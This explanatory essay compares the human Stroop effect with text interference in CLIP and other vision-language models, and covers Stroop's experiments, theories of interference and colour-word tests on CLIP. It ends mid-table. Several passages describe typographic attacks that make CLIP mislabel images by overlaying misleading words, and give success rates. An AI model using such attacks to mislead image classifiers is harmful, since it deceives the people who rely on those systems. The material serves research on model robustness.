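# The Stroop effect as an analogy for text interference in vision-language models

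## The Stroop task and how a contrastive model labels an image

In the Stroop effect, people name the ink colour of a word more slowly and make more errors when the word spells a different colour. Someone who sees RED in blue ink takes longer to say "blue" than someone who sees a plain blue square, and sometimes says "red" instead. John Ridley Stroop, an American psychologist, published the effect in 1935. By the time MacLeod published *Half a Century of Research on the Stroop Effect* in 1991, the literature included more than 700 articles.

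CLIP, a model for matching images with text that OpenAI released in 2021, fails in a way that looks similar. When OpenAI researchers taped a piece of paper with the word "iPod" to an apple, CLIP labelled the apple an iPod. According to Gizmodo, CLIP gave this wrong label higher confidence than its label for the bare apple. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021), which reports tests of this kind, draws the comparison with Stroop and also tests CLIP on naming the ink colours of colour words.

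How far the analogy holds depends on what Stroop measured and how CLIP labels an image.

### Stroop's three experiments

Psychologists had known since the 1880s that people take longer to name a colour than to read the word for it. Stroop (1935), in *Studies of Interference in Serial Verbal Reactions*, put the colour and the word into one object to see which would get in the way of the other. (The German psychologist Jaensch had apparently combined them already in 1929. MacLeod thinks he may deserve part of the credit but finds "Jaensch-Stroop effect" too unwieldy a label.)

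Stroop used sheets of a hundred items in a ten-by-ten grid, with five colours: red, blue, green, brown and purple. No word appeared in its own colour, and each appeared equally often in the other four. People worked through a sheet aloud as fast as they could, correcting mistakes as they went, while Stroop timed each sheet with a stopwatch.

In the first experiment, 70 undergraduates read words and ignored the ink colour. They took an average of 41.0 seconds to read a hundred words in black and 43.3 seconds to read the same words in mismatched inks. Stroop did not regard the 2.3-second difference as reliable, and MacLeod calls it far from significant, which slightly understates the original result. Stroop's table gives the difference as 3.64 times its probable error, an old unit equal to about two thirds of a standard error. That is roughly two and a half standard errors from zero, enough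 to be significant at the 5 per cent level commonly used today. But MacLeod found almost no difference when he repeated the experiment with 50 people, so any effect of mismatched ink on reading is very small.

In the second experiment, a hundred students used the same mismatched sheet but named the ink colors instead of reading the words. They also named the same inks, in the same order, on a sheet of solid squares. They averaged 63.3 seconds for the squares and 110.3 for the words, which is 47 seconds, or 74 per cent, longer. That is about 0.63 seconds per item for the squares and 1.10 for the words. These times include a penalty Stroop added for each uncorrected mistake, using a rule he admitted was arbitrary, but the means without it are similar, at 63.0 and 108.7 seconds.

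| Task (100 items) | Who ran it | People | Comparison sheet (s) | Mismatched sheet (s) | Difference (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the words | Stroop | 70 | 41.00 | 43.30 | 2.30 |
| Reading the words | MacLeod | 50 | 41.16 | 41.58 | 0.42 |
| Naming the inks | Stroop | 100 | 63.3 | 110.3 | 47.0 |
| Naming the inks | MacLeod | 40 | 59.76 | 102.27 | 42.51 |

In people, the interference shows up almost entirely as slower responses. On the mismatched sheets, 59 of the 100 students left errors uncorrected, averaging 2.6 in 200 responses, so these errors made up less than 1 per cent of the whole group's answers. This is largely because Stroop's instructions required students to correct their mistakes. A student who said "red" instead of "blue" had to go back and say "blue", which added to the recorded time.

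The third experiment tested whether practice reduces the effect. Thirty-two undergraduates at the University of Arizona spent eight days naming the ink colours of mismatched words, 200 a day. Their time for 50 items fell from 49.6 seconds on the first day to 32.8 on the last. They also got faster at naming plain patches of colour, from 28.7 seconds before the practice to 24.7 after it, so part of the improvement was unrelated to the words. Compared with the patches, the mismatched words added about 21 seconds per 50 items at the start and about 8 at the end. These differences are approximate because Stroop timed the patches only before and after the practice, not on each day.

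The eight days of practice temporarily slowed the students' reading of mismatched words. They took 19.4 seconds to read 50 words before the practice, 34.8 seconds just after it, and 22.0 seconds the next day. MacLeod identifies this as the first report of a reverse Stroop effect, in which the ink colour disturbs responses to the word. In the first two experiments, words disturbed colour naming far more than colours disturbed reading. So training can shift this asymmetry, at least for a day or so. Stroop attributed the asymmetry to people getting much more practice at reading words than at naming colours.

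### Three kinds of item

Psychologists now classify the items in such experiments by how word and ink relate. In a congruent item they agree, as with RED in red ink. In an incongruent item they conflict, as with RED in blue ink. A neutral item, such as a blue square or a row of blue Xs, has no competing colour word. Interference is the loss of speed or accuracy on incongruent items compared with neutral ones, and the congruency effect is the difference in performance between incongruent and congruent items. The congruency effect can be larger than interference because a matching word sometimes speeds people up, but this speed-up appears less consistently than interference, according to the University of Nottingham's teaching text *Interference tasks and cognitive control*.

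Stroop's 47-second difference is interference in the strict sense, because he never used congruent items. MacLeod has heard people say that he did. Stroop timed whole lists, and researchers began timing individual items in the 1960s.

The choice of comparison matters just as much with a model. Suppose a test contains only congruent and incongruent images, and the model does far better on the congruent ones. The wrong word may have lowered its accuracy, or the right word may have revealed the answer to a model that could barely detect the colour. The test needs neutral images to separate these two effects.

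### How CLIP arrives at a label

CLIP is a contrastive model. It consists of two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, and each turns its input into an embedding, a long list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. The two kinds of arrow live in the same space, so it makes sense to ask how closely an image's arrow lines up with a sentence's. The usual measure is cosine similarity,

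$$s = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

where $u$ is the image embedding and $v$ the text embedding. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles.

Training makes the arrows line up. The paper that introduced CLIP, *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), describes a collection of 400 million images from the internet, each with the text that accompanied it. Training goes through this collection in batches. A batch of $N$ images and their $N$ captions gives a table of $N \times N$ similarities, in which $N$ entries belong to true pairs and the rest to wrong ones. Training adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score higher and the wrong ones lower. In effect, the model learns to pick the right caption for each image from the $N$ captions, and the right image for each caption from the $N$ images.

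The CLIP paper contrasts matching images to captions with the harder job of predicting a caption's exact words. Matching only requires the encoders to capture whatever distinguishes one caption from the others in the batch. *Generative Models* (2026) notes that the only supervision is which text came with which image. That pairing doesn't indicate whether a caption describes the scene, names a brand or repeats the lettering on a sign.

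After training, CLIP can sort images into categories that nobody trained it on. The user writes a list of candidate captions, usually by putting each category into a template such as "A photo of a {label}." For a contrastive model these candidate captions are the prompts. The text encoder turns each one into an embedding, the image encoder does the same for the picture, and the similarities $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ go through a function called the softmax, which converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

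$$p_k = \frac{e^{100\,s_k}}{\sum_j e^{100\,s_j}}.$$

The candidate with the largest $p_k$ becomes the label. The factor of 100 is a scale, the inverse of the temperature. CLIP learns this scale during training, and its developers capped it at 100.

The factor of 100 turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.27 with "A photo of an iPod." and 0.24 with "A photo of an apple." Multiplied by 100, these become 27 and 24. The first candidate then outweighs the second by a factor of $e^3$, about 20, and the softmax gives 95 per cent against 5. Without the factor of 100, the same similarities would give 50.7 per cent against 49.3. With it, a gap of 0.01 already yields 73 to 27, and a gap of 0.05 more than 99 to 1. A word on a piece of paper can therefore flip the output from a confident right label to a confident wrong one by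 changing the similarities by a few hundredths, without dominating the image's embedding.

The percentages are also relative to the list. Similarities of 0.77 and 0.74 would produce the same 95 per cent, while adding a third caption with a similarity of 0.26 to the original list would lower the winner's share to about 71 per cent. If no caption on the list mentions an iPod, "iPod" cannot be the answer. Stroop could tell a student to ignore the word, but CLIP has no separate input for instructions, so a user who wants an answer about the ink can specify that only in the wording of the captions.

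### Typographic attacks, and models that write their answers

A typographic attack puts a misleading word in an image so that a model labels the image by that word. Goh and colleagues coined the term for handwritten labels on household objects. They then measured how often such attacks succeed by overlaying text on a thousand photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. The top label for one picture of a chihuahua was "Chihuahua", at 17.5 per cent. With "pizza" laid over the picture eight times, "pizza" rose to 83.7 per cent and "Chihuahua" fell to 1.5 per cent.

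Success varied widely with the text added. Linear probes, which are simple classifiers fitted to the image encoder's output, labelled 95.4 per cent of the photographs as waste containers when the text was "trash", 62.2 per cent as great white sharks when it was "shark", and 36.4 per cent as piggy banks when it was a string of dollar signs. In each case, the text changed only 7 to 8 per cent of the pixels. Linear probes do not use candidate captions, so the text must have affected the image encoder's output before any comparison with captions.

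In Stroop's sheets, the word and the colour belonged to the same printed marks, whereas the apple and its note are separate objects side by side. The apple example is therefore closer to picture-word interference, in which people name a picture more slowly when a mismatched word is printed on it. The direct counterpart of Stroop's task is an image of a colour word printed in a different colour, with colour names as the candidate labels.

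Researchers have run such tests on two kinds of model, contrastive and generative. A generative vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer, as chat assistants that accept pictures do. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) describes how most such systems work. The image is first turned into tokens, the small units that language models work with, and a language model then uses these to predict the answer one token at a time. Here the prompt is the question or instruction. A user can type "name the ink and ignore the word", which is nearly what Stroop told his students, and the answer can be anything the model can write, including a description of the conflict.

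That freedom may not protect a model from text interference. OpenAI regarded typographic attacks as a peculiarity of CLIP that came from training on images and text together, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. Xie and Alanwar gave six vision-language models conflicting cues, and many of the answers copied the text. Their text cues are not quite the same as a word taped to an apple, but the result suggests that text interference extends well beyond CLIP.

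A model's wrong label and the 47-second delay in people are different measurements, and a word could cause them for unrelated reasons. The human effect has a specific pattern that distinguishes it from general clumsiness. Words interfere with colour naming far more than colours interfere with reading. The interference persists when people try to ignore the word, which psychologists call automaticity. It also changes with the task and the word's meaning, and tends to shrink just after an incongruent item. Experimenters can look for each of these features in a model if the test has the right items and comparison.

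## What human Stroop experiments show and how they are explained

MacLeod identified 18 reliable findings in the Stroop literature and judged each theory by whether it could explain them. The findings most relevant to a comparison with vision-language models concern practice, the layout of the display, the form of the answer and the mix of trials. When experimenters changed one of these, the interference grew, shrank or switched direction.

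### Learning to read, and learning to name shapes

Words interfere only with people who can read them, and interference appears with schooling. MacLeod describes a 1927 study in which Lund found that children below reading age named colours faster than they read colour words, although he had made sure that they knew the words. Adults show the opposite order. Schiller (1966), in *Developmental Study of Color-Word Interference*, tested children from the first grade upwards and university students. Interference was small in the first grade, largest in the second and third grades, and then declined towards adulthood.

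This decline is evidence against the idea that better reading simply means more interference, since children keep improving as readers after the third grade. But they also get better at naming colours over those years, and probably at sticking to an instruction. In Ligon's 1932 data, both reading and colour naming sped up from grade 1 to grade 9. Ligon thought the gap between them stayed the same, which would count against practice as the explanation for it. Stroop re-examined the figures in 1935 and found that the two skills had improved by different amounts.

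Children of different ages differ in much more than reading, so a training experiment gives cleaner evidence. In *Training and Stroop-like Interference*, MacLeod and Dunbar (1988) taught people to call four arbitrary shapes by colour names, such as "green". The shapes were white during training. On test days they appeared in colours that matched or contradicted their new names, and people named either the shape or the colour. The results below are from the summary by Cohen, Dunbar and McClelland (1990) in *On the Control of Automatic Processes*.

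| Practice | Trials per shape | Speed of shape naming | Effect of colour on naming the shape | Effect of shape on naming the colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 72 | over 100 ms slower than colour naming | interference, and a smaller speed-up from matching colours | none |
| 5 days | 504 | clearly faster than on day 1 | interference and speed-up | some interference |
| 20 days | 2,520 | slightly faster than colour naming | much smaller | large interference, small speed-up |

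After one day of training, colours interfered with shape naming, just as words interfere with colour naming in Stroop's task, and shapes did not interfere with colour naming. After twenty days, this pattern had reversed. Participants had been able to name colours since childhood, but that skill became subject to interference because shape naming had become stronger. The asymmetry therefore depends on the relative strength of the two skills, and the dominant skill need not be reading.

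However, practice on the weaker task does not necessarily eliminate the interference. Shor and colleagues (1972) had people name the directions of arrows with conflicting direction words inside them, and some interference remained after 30 to 50 days of training. Stroop's students also still showed some interference after eight days of naming ink colors.

### Weakening the word

Many changes to the display have little effect on interference. According to MacLeod, it persists when the word runs vertically, when only its first three letters remain, and even when only its first letter does, as with a B in red ink. Peretti (1971) varied how competitive the instructions were and found substantial interference either way. Separating the word from the colour has a bigger effect. Dyer and Severance (1973) showed the word separately, up to a tenth of a second before a colour patch, and found about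 half the usual interference.

Kahneman and Chajczyk (1983), in *Tests of the Automaticity of Reading*, used this kind of separated display. People named the colour of a bar while a colour word stood above or below it. On some trials, a second word, unrelated to colour, stood on the other side of the bar. This extra word roughly halved the colour word's influence, an effect called dilution. If people read every word in view without any limit on capacity, adding a second word should have made no difference. The extra word seems to have competed for attention and sometimes drawn it away from the colour word.

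In *The Stroop Effect and the Myth of Automaticity*, Besner, Stolz and Boutilier (1997) coloured a single letter of the word instead of all the letters, and people pressed keys to identify the colour. Colouring only one letter reduced the Stroop effect and in some conditions eliminated it, even though the word was as legible as before and its meaning still contradicted the colour. They attributed this to the odd letter drawing attention to itself and away from the word as a whole.

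### Changing the form of the answer

In most Stroop experiments people speak or press a button. MacLeod reviews experiments in which they sorted cards into piles instead. Chmiel (1984) labelled the bins with colour patches in one condition and colour words in another, and found both ordinary interference and the reverse Stroop effect.

In *The Reverse Stroop Effect*, Durgin (2000) reversed the usual asymmetry by having fluent adult readers respond to ordinary coloured words by pointing to one of several colour patches. When they had to point to the patch that matched the ink, an incongruent word hardly slowed them. When they had to point to the patch named by the word, incongruent ink slowed them by an average of 69 milliseconds compared with the same word in grey.

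This result matters for testing models because it shows that the direction of interference depends on the combination of person, stimulus and way of answering. An experimenter who measured only spoken colour names would conclude that words interfere with colours more than colours interfere with words, while one who measured only pointing would conclude the opposite.

### The mix of trials and the trial before

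The congruency effect is also larger when most trials in a list are congruent than when most are incongruent. Logan and Zbrodoff (1979), in *When It Helps to Be Misled*, found that it can reverse. People saw the word ABOVE or BELOW, placed above or below a fixed point, and reported its position. When conflicting trials were common enough, people responded faster to them than to matching ones. Because there were only two positions, a word that usually named the wrong one was as informative as a word that usually named the right one, and people evidently used that information.

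Conflict adaptation is a change on a shorter scale. The congruency effect on a given trial is smaller if the trial just before it was incongruent. Writing $RT$ for response time, with a small letter for the previous trial and a capital for the current one ($c$ or $C$ for congruent, $i$ or $I$ for incongruent), its size is

$$(RT_{cI} - RT_{cC}) - (RT_{iI} - RT_{iC}).$$

A positive result means that the effect shrank after conflict. Gratton, Coles and Donchin (1992) found this pattern in the flanker task, where people identify a central letter and ignore the letters around it. Kerns and colleagues (2004) reported it for the Stroop task.

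Simple repetition can produce the same adaptation as concentrating harder after a difficult trial. Suppose a task has two answers and four possible displays, two congruent and two incongruent, shown in random order. An incongruent display that follows another incongruent one is an exact repeat half the time, while one that follows a congruent display never is. People respond faster to exact repeats. Mayr, Awh and Laurey (2003) separated exact repeats from other trials in a flanker task and found the adaptation only on the repeats. A convincing test therefore needs enough colours that exact repeats can be excluded.

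A similar objection applies to the effect of list composition. With four colours, random pairing makes a quarter of the trials congruent. If an experimenter raises that share to a half, the word RED becomes a good clue to red ink. Schmidt and Besner (2008) argued that people learn these pairings, and that this learning, rather than the control of conflict, produces the effect.

### Speed, and automatic reading

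The oldest accounts start from the fact that people read colour words faster than they name colours. In its simplest form, according to MacLeod's *The Stroop Effect*, the speed account holds that a faster process can affect a slower one but not the reverse. The word is available before the colour when people choose an answer, and they have to overcome it. Palef and Olson (1975) found the pattern this account predicts in position words. Whichever people processed faster, position or meaning, interfered with the other.

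If words interfere with colour naming because reading is faster, giving the colour a head start should produce a reverse Stroop effect, in which the colour interferes with reading. Glaser and Glaser (1982), in *Time Course Analysis of the Stroop Phenomenon*, found that the colour did not interfere with reading even when it appeared up to 400 milliseconds before the word. That head start is about twice the usual difference between the time taken to name a colour and to read a word, which Cohen and colleagues put at about 200 milliseconds.

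The other classic account says that reading is automatic. Cattell suggested this in 1886, writing that people have linked words with their names so often that the process needs no effort, whereas naming a colour takes a voluntary choice. In 1975, Posner and Snyder used this idea to explain the Stroop effect. They assumed that reading is automatic, that colour naming is under voluntary control, and that conflicting outputs slow one of the processes down. On this account, people cannot avoid reading the word when they name its colour, though they can read it without naming the colour.

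MacLeod and Dunbar's results with shapes are a problem for the automaticity account if a process must be either automatic or controlled. By the usual tests of speed and interference, colour naming is controlled when it competes with words but automatic when it competes with shapes that people have only recently learned to name. MacLeod finds both the speed account and the automaticity account inadequate, and sees more promise in theories in which people process the word and the colour in parallel.

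### Pathway strength: two trials worked through

Cohen and colleagues built such a theory as a small neural network, with one pathway for ink colour and one for words. Each pathway has an input unit for red and one for green, which feed two intermediate units. Both pathways lead to the same two output units, for the answers "red" and "green". Two further units represent the instructions "respond to colour" and "respond to word".

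Training adjusted the links between units to bring the network's answers closer to the right ones. Word patterns appeared ten times as often as colour patterns, to reflect how much more people practise reading, and the two never appeared together. The two skills therefore differed only in the amount of training, and the extra training left the word pathway with stronger links.

A unit adds up the signals that reach it, each multiplied by the strength of its link, and converts the total $x$ into an activation between 0 and 1 with the logistic function,

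$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}.$$

This curve is steep around $x = 0$ and flat far from it, and the model's treatment of attention depends on that shape. Every intermediate unit has a built-in input of −4, where the curve is flat, so a further input of 2 raises its activation only from 0.02 to 0.12. When an instruction unit is on, it adds 4 to the units of its own pathway. This brings them back to 0, where the same input of 2 raises the activation from 0.50 to 0.88. The instruction therefore makes one pathway more responsive than the other without providing any information about red or green.

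Suppose the word GREEN is printed in red ink and the instruction is to name the colour. The red colour input connects to its own intermediate unit with a strength of 2.20 and to the rival unit with a strength of −2.20. With the instruction on, these two units settle at $\sigma(2.20) = 0.90$ and $\sigma(-2.20) = 0.10$. The corresponding strengths in the word pathway are 2.63 and −2.63, but the −4 still applies there, so the GREEN unit reaches $\sigma(2.63 - 4) = 0.20$ and the RED unit stays near zero.

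The links from the intermediate units to the answers have strengths of plus or minus 1.3 for colour and plus or minus 2.5 for words. The total arriving at the answer "red" is

$$1.3\,(0.90 - 0.10) - 2.5\,(0.20 - 0.00) = 1.04 - 0.50 = 0.54.$$

The total for "green" is −0.54. The correct answer has the higher activation, 0.63 against 0.37, but the word cuts the correct answer's lead in the totals by about half.

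The network's response time depends on counters, one for each answer, that start at 0. In each processing cycle, a counter gains on average one tenth of the difference between its answer's activation and the other answer's, and the network responds when a counter reaches 1. A difference of 0.63 − 0.37 = 0.26 adds 0.026 per cycle, so the response takes about 38 cycles. If no word were shown, the difference would be 0.48 and the response would take about 21 cycles.

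The word-reading trial uses the same links with the other instruction on. Let the word be RED and the ink green. The word units now settle at 0.933 and 0.067, and the green ink gets only $\sigma(2.20 - 4) = 0.14$ through its unattended pathway. The total for "red" is

$$2.5\,(0.933 - 0.067) - 1.3\,(0.14 - 0.00) = 2.16 - 0.18 = 1.98.$$

Removing the ink colour would raise this to 2.16, but the answer would hardly change because the output unit is already close to its maximum. The table gives the totals for all six kinds of trial with "red" as the correct answer.

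| Task | Item | Total for "red" | Activation of "red" | Activation of "green" | Cycles to respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name the colour | red ink, no word | 1.04 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 20.9 |
| Name the colour | GREEN in red ink | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 38.1 |
| Name the colour | RED in red ink | 1.54 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 15.4 |
| Read the word | RED, no colour | 2.16 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 12.6 |
| Read the word | RED in green ink | 1.98 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 13.2 |
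| Read the word | RED in red ink | 2.35 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 12.1 |

These cycle counts use the final activations. They leave out the full simulation's random noise and the time the activations take to build up, so only their order and rough proportions are meaningful. They still reproduce most of the basic human findings. Reading is faster than colour naming, the word strongly affects colour naming, and the ink barely affects reading. A conflicting word slows colour naming by about 17 cycles, while a matching word speeds it up by only about 5. Cohen and colleagues did not design the network to produce this asymmetry. It follows from the shape of the logistic curve, where subtracting from a fairly high total changes the activation more than adding the same amount.

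With neither instruction unit on, the total for "red" on the conflict trial is 0.18 − 0.50 = −0.32, so by default the network answers with the word, "green". On this account, people name the ink correctly because the instruction makes the weaker ink pathway sensitive enough to determine the answer. They do it slowly because the stronger word pathway still sends some conflicting signal.

For displays that separate the word from the colour, Cohen and colleagues changed the resting total of unattended units from −4 to −4.9. The word's contribution then drops from 0.50 to 0.23, in line with the halved interference Dyer and Severance measured. But they chose this value to suit the experiment, and the theory does not determine it in advance.

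To simulate the shape experiment, they added a third pathway with untrained links to the answers and gave it as many exposures as people had received. The roles of shape and colour reversed between day 1 and day 20, as in people, though the links in the colour pathway started no weaker than before. The fit was poorer on day 5, when people showed substantial interference in both directions but the network's two pathways, by then similar in strength, barely interfered with each other. The timing experiment showed a smaller mismatch. When the colour appeared well before the word, it interfered slightly with the network's reading but not with that of Glaser and Glaser's participants, although Neumann did find a little interference of this kind in people.

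### Where the control comes from

The 1990 network does not explain what switches on an instruction unit, and it has no way to change from one trial to the next. Bugg (2014) describes conflict monitoring, the account that has most influenced later work. In this account, "a relatively dumb system" detects conflict, and control is adjusted according to the amount of conflict, so no inner agent has to decide to try harder.

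Botvinick and colleagues proposed this account in 2001. According to Blais, Robidoux and colleagues (2007), Botvinick's group reused a later version of the Stroop network and measured conflict as the competition between its response units. Multiplying the two answers' activations in the table gives a rough version of this measure, which is high when both answers are active at once. It is 0.23 for GREEN in red ink, 0.19 for red ink alone and 0.15 for RED in red ink. In this account, high conflict on one trial strengthens attention to colour on the next, which shrinks the congruency effect. A list with many incongruent trials keeps control high throughout, so the same mechanism explains both conflict adaptation and the effect of the share of congruent trials, provided that both are effects of control. Repetition and learned pairings remain the rival explanations.

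### Translation between colours and words

Strength of practice does not explain Durgin's result. People have spent years reading and very little time pointing at colour patches, yet pointing made the ink dominant. Virzi and Egeth (1985) had already offered an explanation for this kind of reversal in *Toward a Translational Model of Stroop Interference*. They proposed that people handle colours in one code and words in another, and that interference arises when someone has to translate the relevant information into the code that the irrelevant information is already in.

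Naming an ink colour requires translating the colour into a word. The written word needs no translation, so it interferes. Pointing to a patch that matches the ink requires no translation, so the word does not interfere. Pointing to the patch that a word names requires translating the word into a colour, so the ink interferes because it is already a colour. Sugg and McDonald (1994) compared answers given as colours with answers given as words, varying the timing of colour and word, and their results broadly favoured this kind of account.

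Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment by McClain (1983), described by MacLeod, who played people words about pitch, such as "high", at a pitch that could contradict them. People reported either the word or the pitch by speaking, pressing a button or humming. Speaking and pressing a button produced interference when people reported the pitch but not the word, while humming produced interference when they reported the word but not the pitch. Treisman and Fearnley (1969) found something similar when people sorted cards by whether two items on them were the same. People sorted quickly when they compared two words or two colours, and more slowly when they compared a word with a colour.

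Card sorting also poses a problem for the translation account. In Tecce and Happ's experiment (1964), the piles were marked with colour patches, so sorting by ink should have needed no translation, yet incongruent words made it much slower than sorting cards with colours only. People may still silently name the colour while they look for the right pile. That would reconcile the result with the account, but the experimenter could then no longer tell from the task alone whether translation takes place.

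### Which is easier to tell apart

Melara and Algom (2003), in *Driven by Information*, attribute much of the effect to the stimuli. In a typical Stroop display, the words are large, clear and quite different from one another, while the colours may be harder to tell apart. They call how easily items can be told apart discriminability. An experimenter can measure it by timing people as they sort colours while the word stays the same, and then as they sort words while the colour stays the same. If people sort the words faster, their attention tends to go to the words, and the words interfere.

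On this view, the usual asymmetry is partly an artifact of how psychologists print their stimuli. Melara and Mounts (1993) had tested this by making words harder to tell apart than colours, and found that the asymmetry could reverse. Melara and Algom add a second factor, which is that many designs include so many congruent trials that word and colour are correlated. Because the word then helps to predict the colour, giving it some attention is useful even for people told to ignore it.

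This account conflicts with the pathway-strength account less than it first seems to. In the pathway-strength network, a faint or blurred word could still send a weaker signal down a strong pathway. The two accounts differ on what an experimenter should do first. If Melara and Algom are right, comparing word interference with colour interference means little until someone has checked that the words and colours are about equally easy to identify, whether the subject is a person or a vision-language model.

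### Interference as a price for speed

Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues (2025), in *How the Stroop Effect Arises from Optimal Response Times*, ask why a well-tuned system would process the word at all. Their model has two self-organising maps, grids whose neighbouring units learn to respond to similar inputs. One map represents 16 colours and the other their Spanish names. A colour activates the first map, which gradually passes its activity to the second, where a written word may already have activated a competing name. The model responds when the second map's uncertainty falls below a threshold. The researchers set the strength of the written word's input to the value that best balanced speed on congruent and incongruent items against errors on incongruent ones. That value was 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the best balance included substantial input from the word.

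With that setting, the model named the colour correctly on all congruent items, 87.5 per cent of items without a word and 83.0 per cent of incongruent items. Compared with congruent items, correct answers took about 55 steps longer on incongruent items and about 36 steps longer on items without a word. Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that the Stroop effect is a side effect of using words that usually help, since in daily life the language around an object probably agrees with it more often than not. This explanation is appealing, but the model matches human results only loosely. A matching word saves it about 36 steps and a conflicting word adds only about 19, whereas in people a conflicting word regularly slows colour naming more than a matching word speeds it up. The model also only names colours, so it cannot explain the asymmetry between colour naming and reading.

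### Is reading automatic, and where does the conflict arise?

Besner and his colleagues called it a "myth" that people read words for meaning whether or not they intend to, because colouring a single letter can remove the Stroop effect. Marmurek (2003) repeated the single-letter manipulation with spoken answers and still found interference, which he took as a sign that reading is automatic. Both results may be right, since the form of the answer matters a great deal in other Stroop experiments. Raz and colleagues (2002) gave highly suggestible people a hypnotic suggestion that the words would look like meaningless foreign symbols, and the interference disappeared.

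Much of this dispute is about what "automatic" means. The findings on dilution, single letters and hypnosis count against the claim that reading needs no attention and cannot be stopped. The evidence is strong for the weaker claim that reading tends to happen unintentionally and is hard to stop, since people in the standard task would do better not to read the words but mostly cannot avoid it. Cohen and colleagues argue that automaticity is a matter of degree and that even a strong pathway depends to some extent on attention.

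Researchers also disagree about the stage at which the word interferes, and Parris, Augustinova and others have edited a collection of articles on the question, *The Locus of the Stroop Effect*. In the 1990 network the two pathways meet only at the answers, so all the conflict is between responses, although its designers allow that pathways could cross at any point after the first sensory stage. Klein (1964) found that colour words interfered most when they were also possible answers. Other colour words interfered less, as did words such as LEMON that only suggest a colour. Competition between answers can explain why the possible answers interfered most, but LEMON was never an answer, so some of the conflict seems to concern meaning.

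The way the eye and brain encode colour, even before any word comes into play, may also contribute to the interference. Prabhakaran and colleagues cite work by Laeng and others that found weaker interference for opponent colours, such as blue and yellow, than for pairs such as blue and red. Their own model did not reproduce the difference, and they attribute this to its small set of colours.

De Houwer (2003) tried to separate conflict in meaning from conflict in response by assigning two colours to each key. If red and blue share a key, the word RED in blue ink conflicts in meaning, but both colours require the same key press. People responded more slowly to these same-key items than to congruent ones, and more slowly still when the word and ink required different keys. Conflict therefore seemed to slow people at both the meaning and response stages. Hasshim and Parris (2014) then compared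 same-key items with neutral words and found no reliable difference, so the gap between same-key and congruent items may arise because people respond unusually fast to congruent items.

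## CLIP asked to name the ink colour of colour words

Researchers first gave CLIP the Stroop task in March 2021, two months after OpenAI announced the model. According to the author notes to *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that it was learning to read. When the team found that it was using text in images to classify them, he suggested attacking it with misleading words. The article describes these attacks, then covers colour words in two short paragraphs and a figure.

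Goh and colleagues showed CLIP colour words in mismatched inks and had it classify them by ink colour. The candidate captions were "My favorite word, written in the color ...", completed with a colour name. CLIP had "a very high error rate" on these mismatched words. The passage does not include a percentage or the number of images.

They claimed only a resemblance, calling CLIP's response to misleading text "reminiscent of the Stroop effect". They noted that, unlike people, CLIP cannot slow down to compensate for a harder item, so the difficulty appears as errors. They did not claim that the errors have the same cause as the human delay, and they did not test whether the ink disturbs CLIP's reading. OpenAI's post about the work, *multimodal neurons*, describes typographic attacks at length but does not mention Stroop.

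The article contains a possible explanation but does not connect it to the colour-word test. In the last convolutional layer of CLIP's image encoder, Goh and colleagues found a neuron that responds to the colour yellow and also to images of the words "yellow", "banana" and "lemon". The word YELLOW in blue ink should excite that neuron, and the ink should excite any similar neuron for blue. Later stages would then receive evidence for both colours, with little to indicate which came from the letters. This would explain why CLIP confuses the word with the ink colour, but not why it usually answers with the word.

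*Language-biased image classification* (2022) presents the Stroop effect as an example of how language can bias human recognition. Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2024) reported the first large test on colour words in *Color in Visual-Language Models*.

### Can CLIP name colours when there is nothing to read?

Before showing CLIP any words, Arias and colleagues tested whether it can name colours. They generated 440,000 images, each with one plain shape, such as a triangle or a circle, on a uniform background. The shape and background always had different colours, chosen from black, white, grey, red, green, blue, yellow, brown, orange, pink and purple. The first three are achromatic (without hue), and the other eight are chromatic.

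The experiment used three kinds of caption: the colour name alone, "The color of the object is ..." and "The color of the background is ...". The table gives the percentage of images for which CLIP named the colour of the shape. For nearly all the other images, it named the colour of the background.

| Background | Shape | Colour name alone | Caption about the object | Caption about the background |
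|---|---|---|---|---|
| chromatic | chromatic | 20.4 | 83.4 | 18.6 |
| achromatic | chromatic | 91.1 | 92.9 | 93.2 |
| chromatic | achromatic | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| achromatic | achromatic | 36.0 | 73.7 | 28.7 |

When both colours were chromatic, CLIP followed the caption well. It named the shape's colour 83 per cent of the time when the caption mentioned the object and 19 per cent when the caption mentioned the background. When the caption contained only a colour name, CLIP mostly named the colour of the background, which usually covers more of the image.

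When only one of the two colours was chromatic, the caption made almost no difference. For a black triangle on a red background, CLIP answered "red" whether the caption asked about the triangle or the background. Arias and colleagues conclude that CLIP does not relate black, white and grey to the concept of colour, and suggest this is because these colours are often backgrounds in image collections. The last row of the table supports a weaker conclusion, since CLIP gave the shape's colour correctly about 74 per cent of the time when black, white and grey were the only colours present. CLIP can evidently use these labels to some extent, but it favours the chromatic colour when there is one.

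These images contain no words, yet a strong cue still overrode the caption, and did so more reliably than a written word does in the later tests. Part of CLIP's apparent Stroop effect may therefore be a more general tendency to answer with the most prominent thing in the image.

### Half a million colour words

For the main test, Arias and colleagues wrote each of the eleven colour names in the ten other colours, on backgrounds that matched neither the word nor the ink. They made 500 images of each of the 990 combinations, varying the typeface, size and position, for a total of 495,000 images. For example, GREEN might appear in pink letters on a yellow background, so that an answer of "green" comes from the word, "pink" from the ink and "yellow" from the background.

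They first compared five captions, including the one from 2021, on images of this kind. The numbers are percentages of answers.

| Caption | Names the word | Names the ink | Names the background | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The word is written in ... font" | 59.53 | 2.35 | 38.03 | 0.09 |
| "My favorite word, written in the color ..." (2021) | 61.01 | 1.98 | 36.98 | 0.04 |
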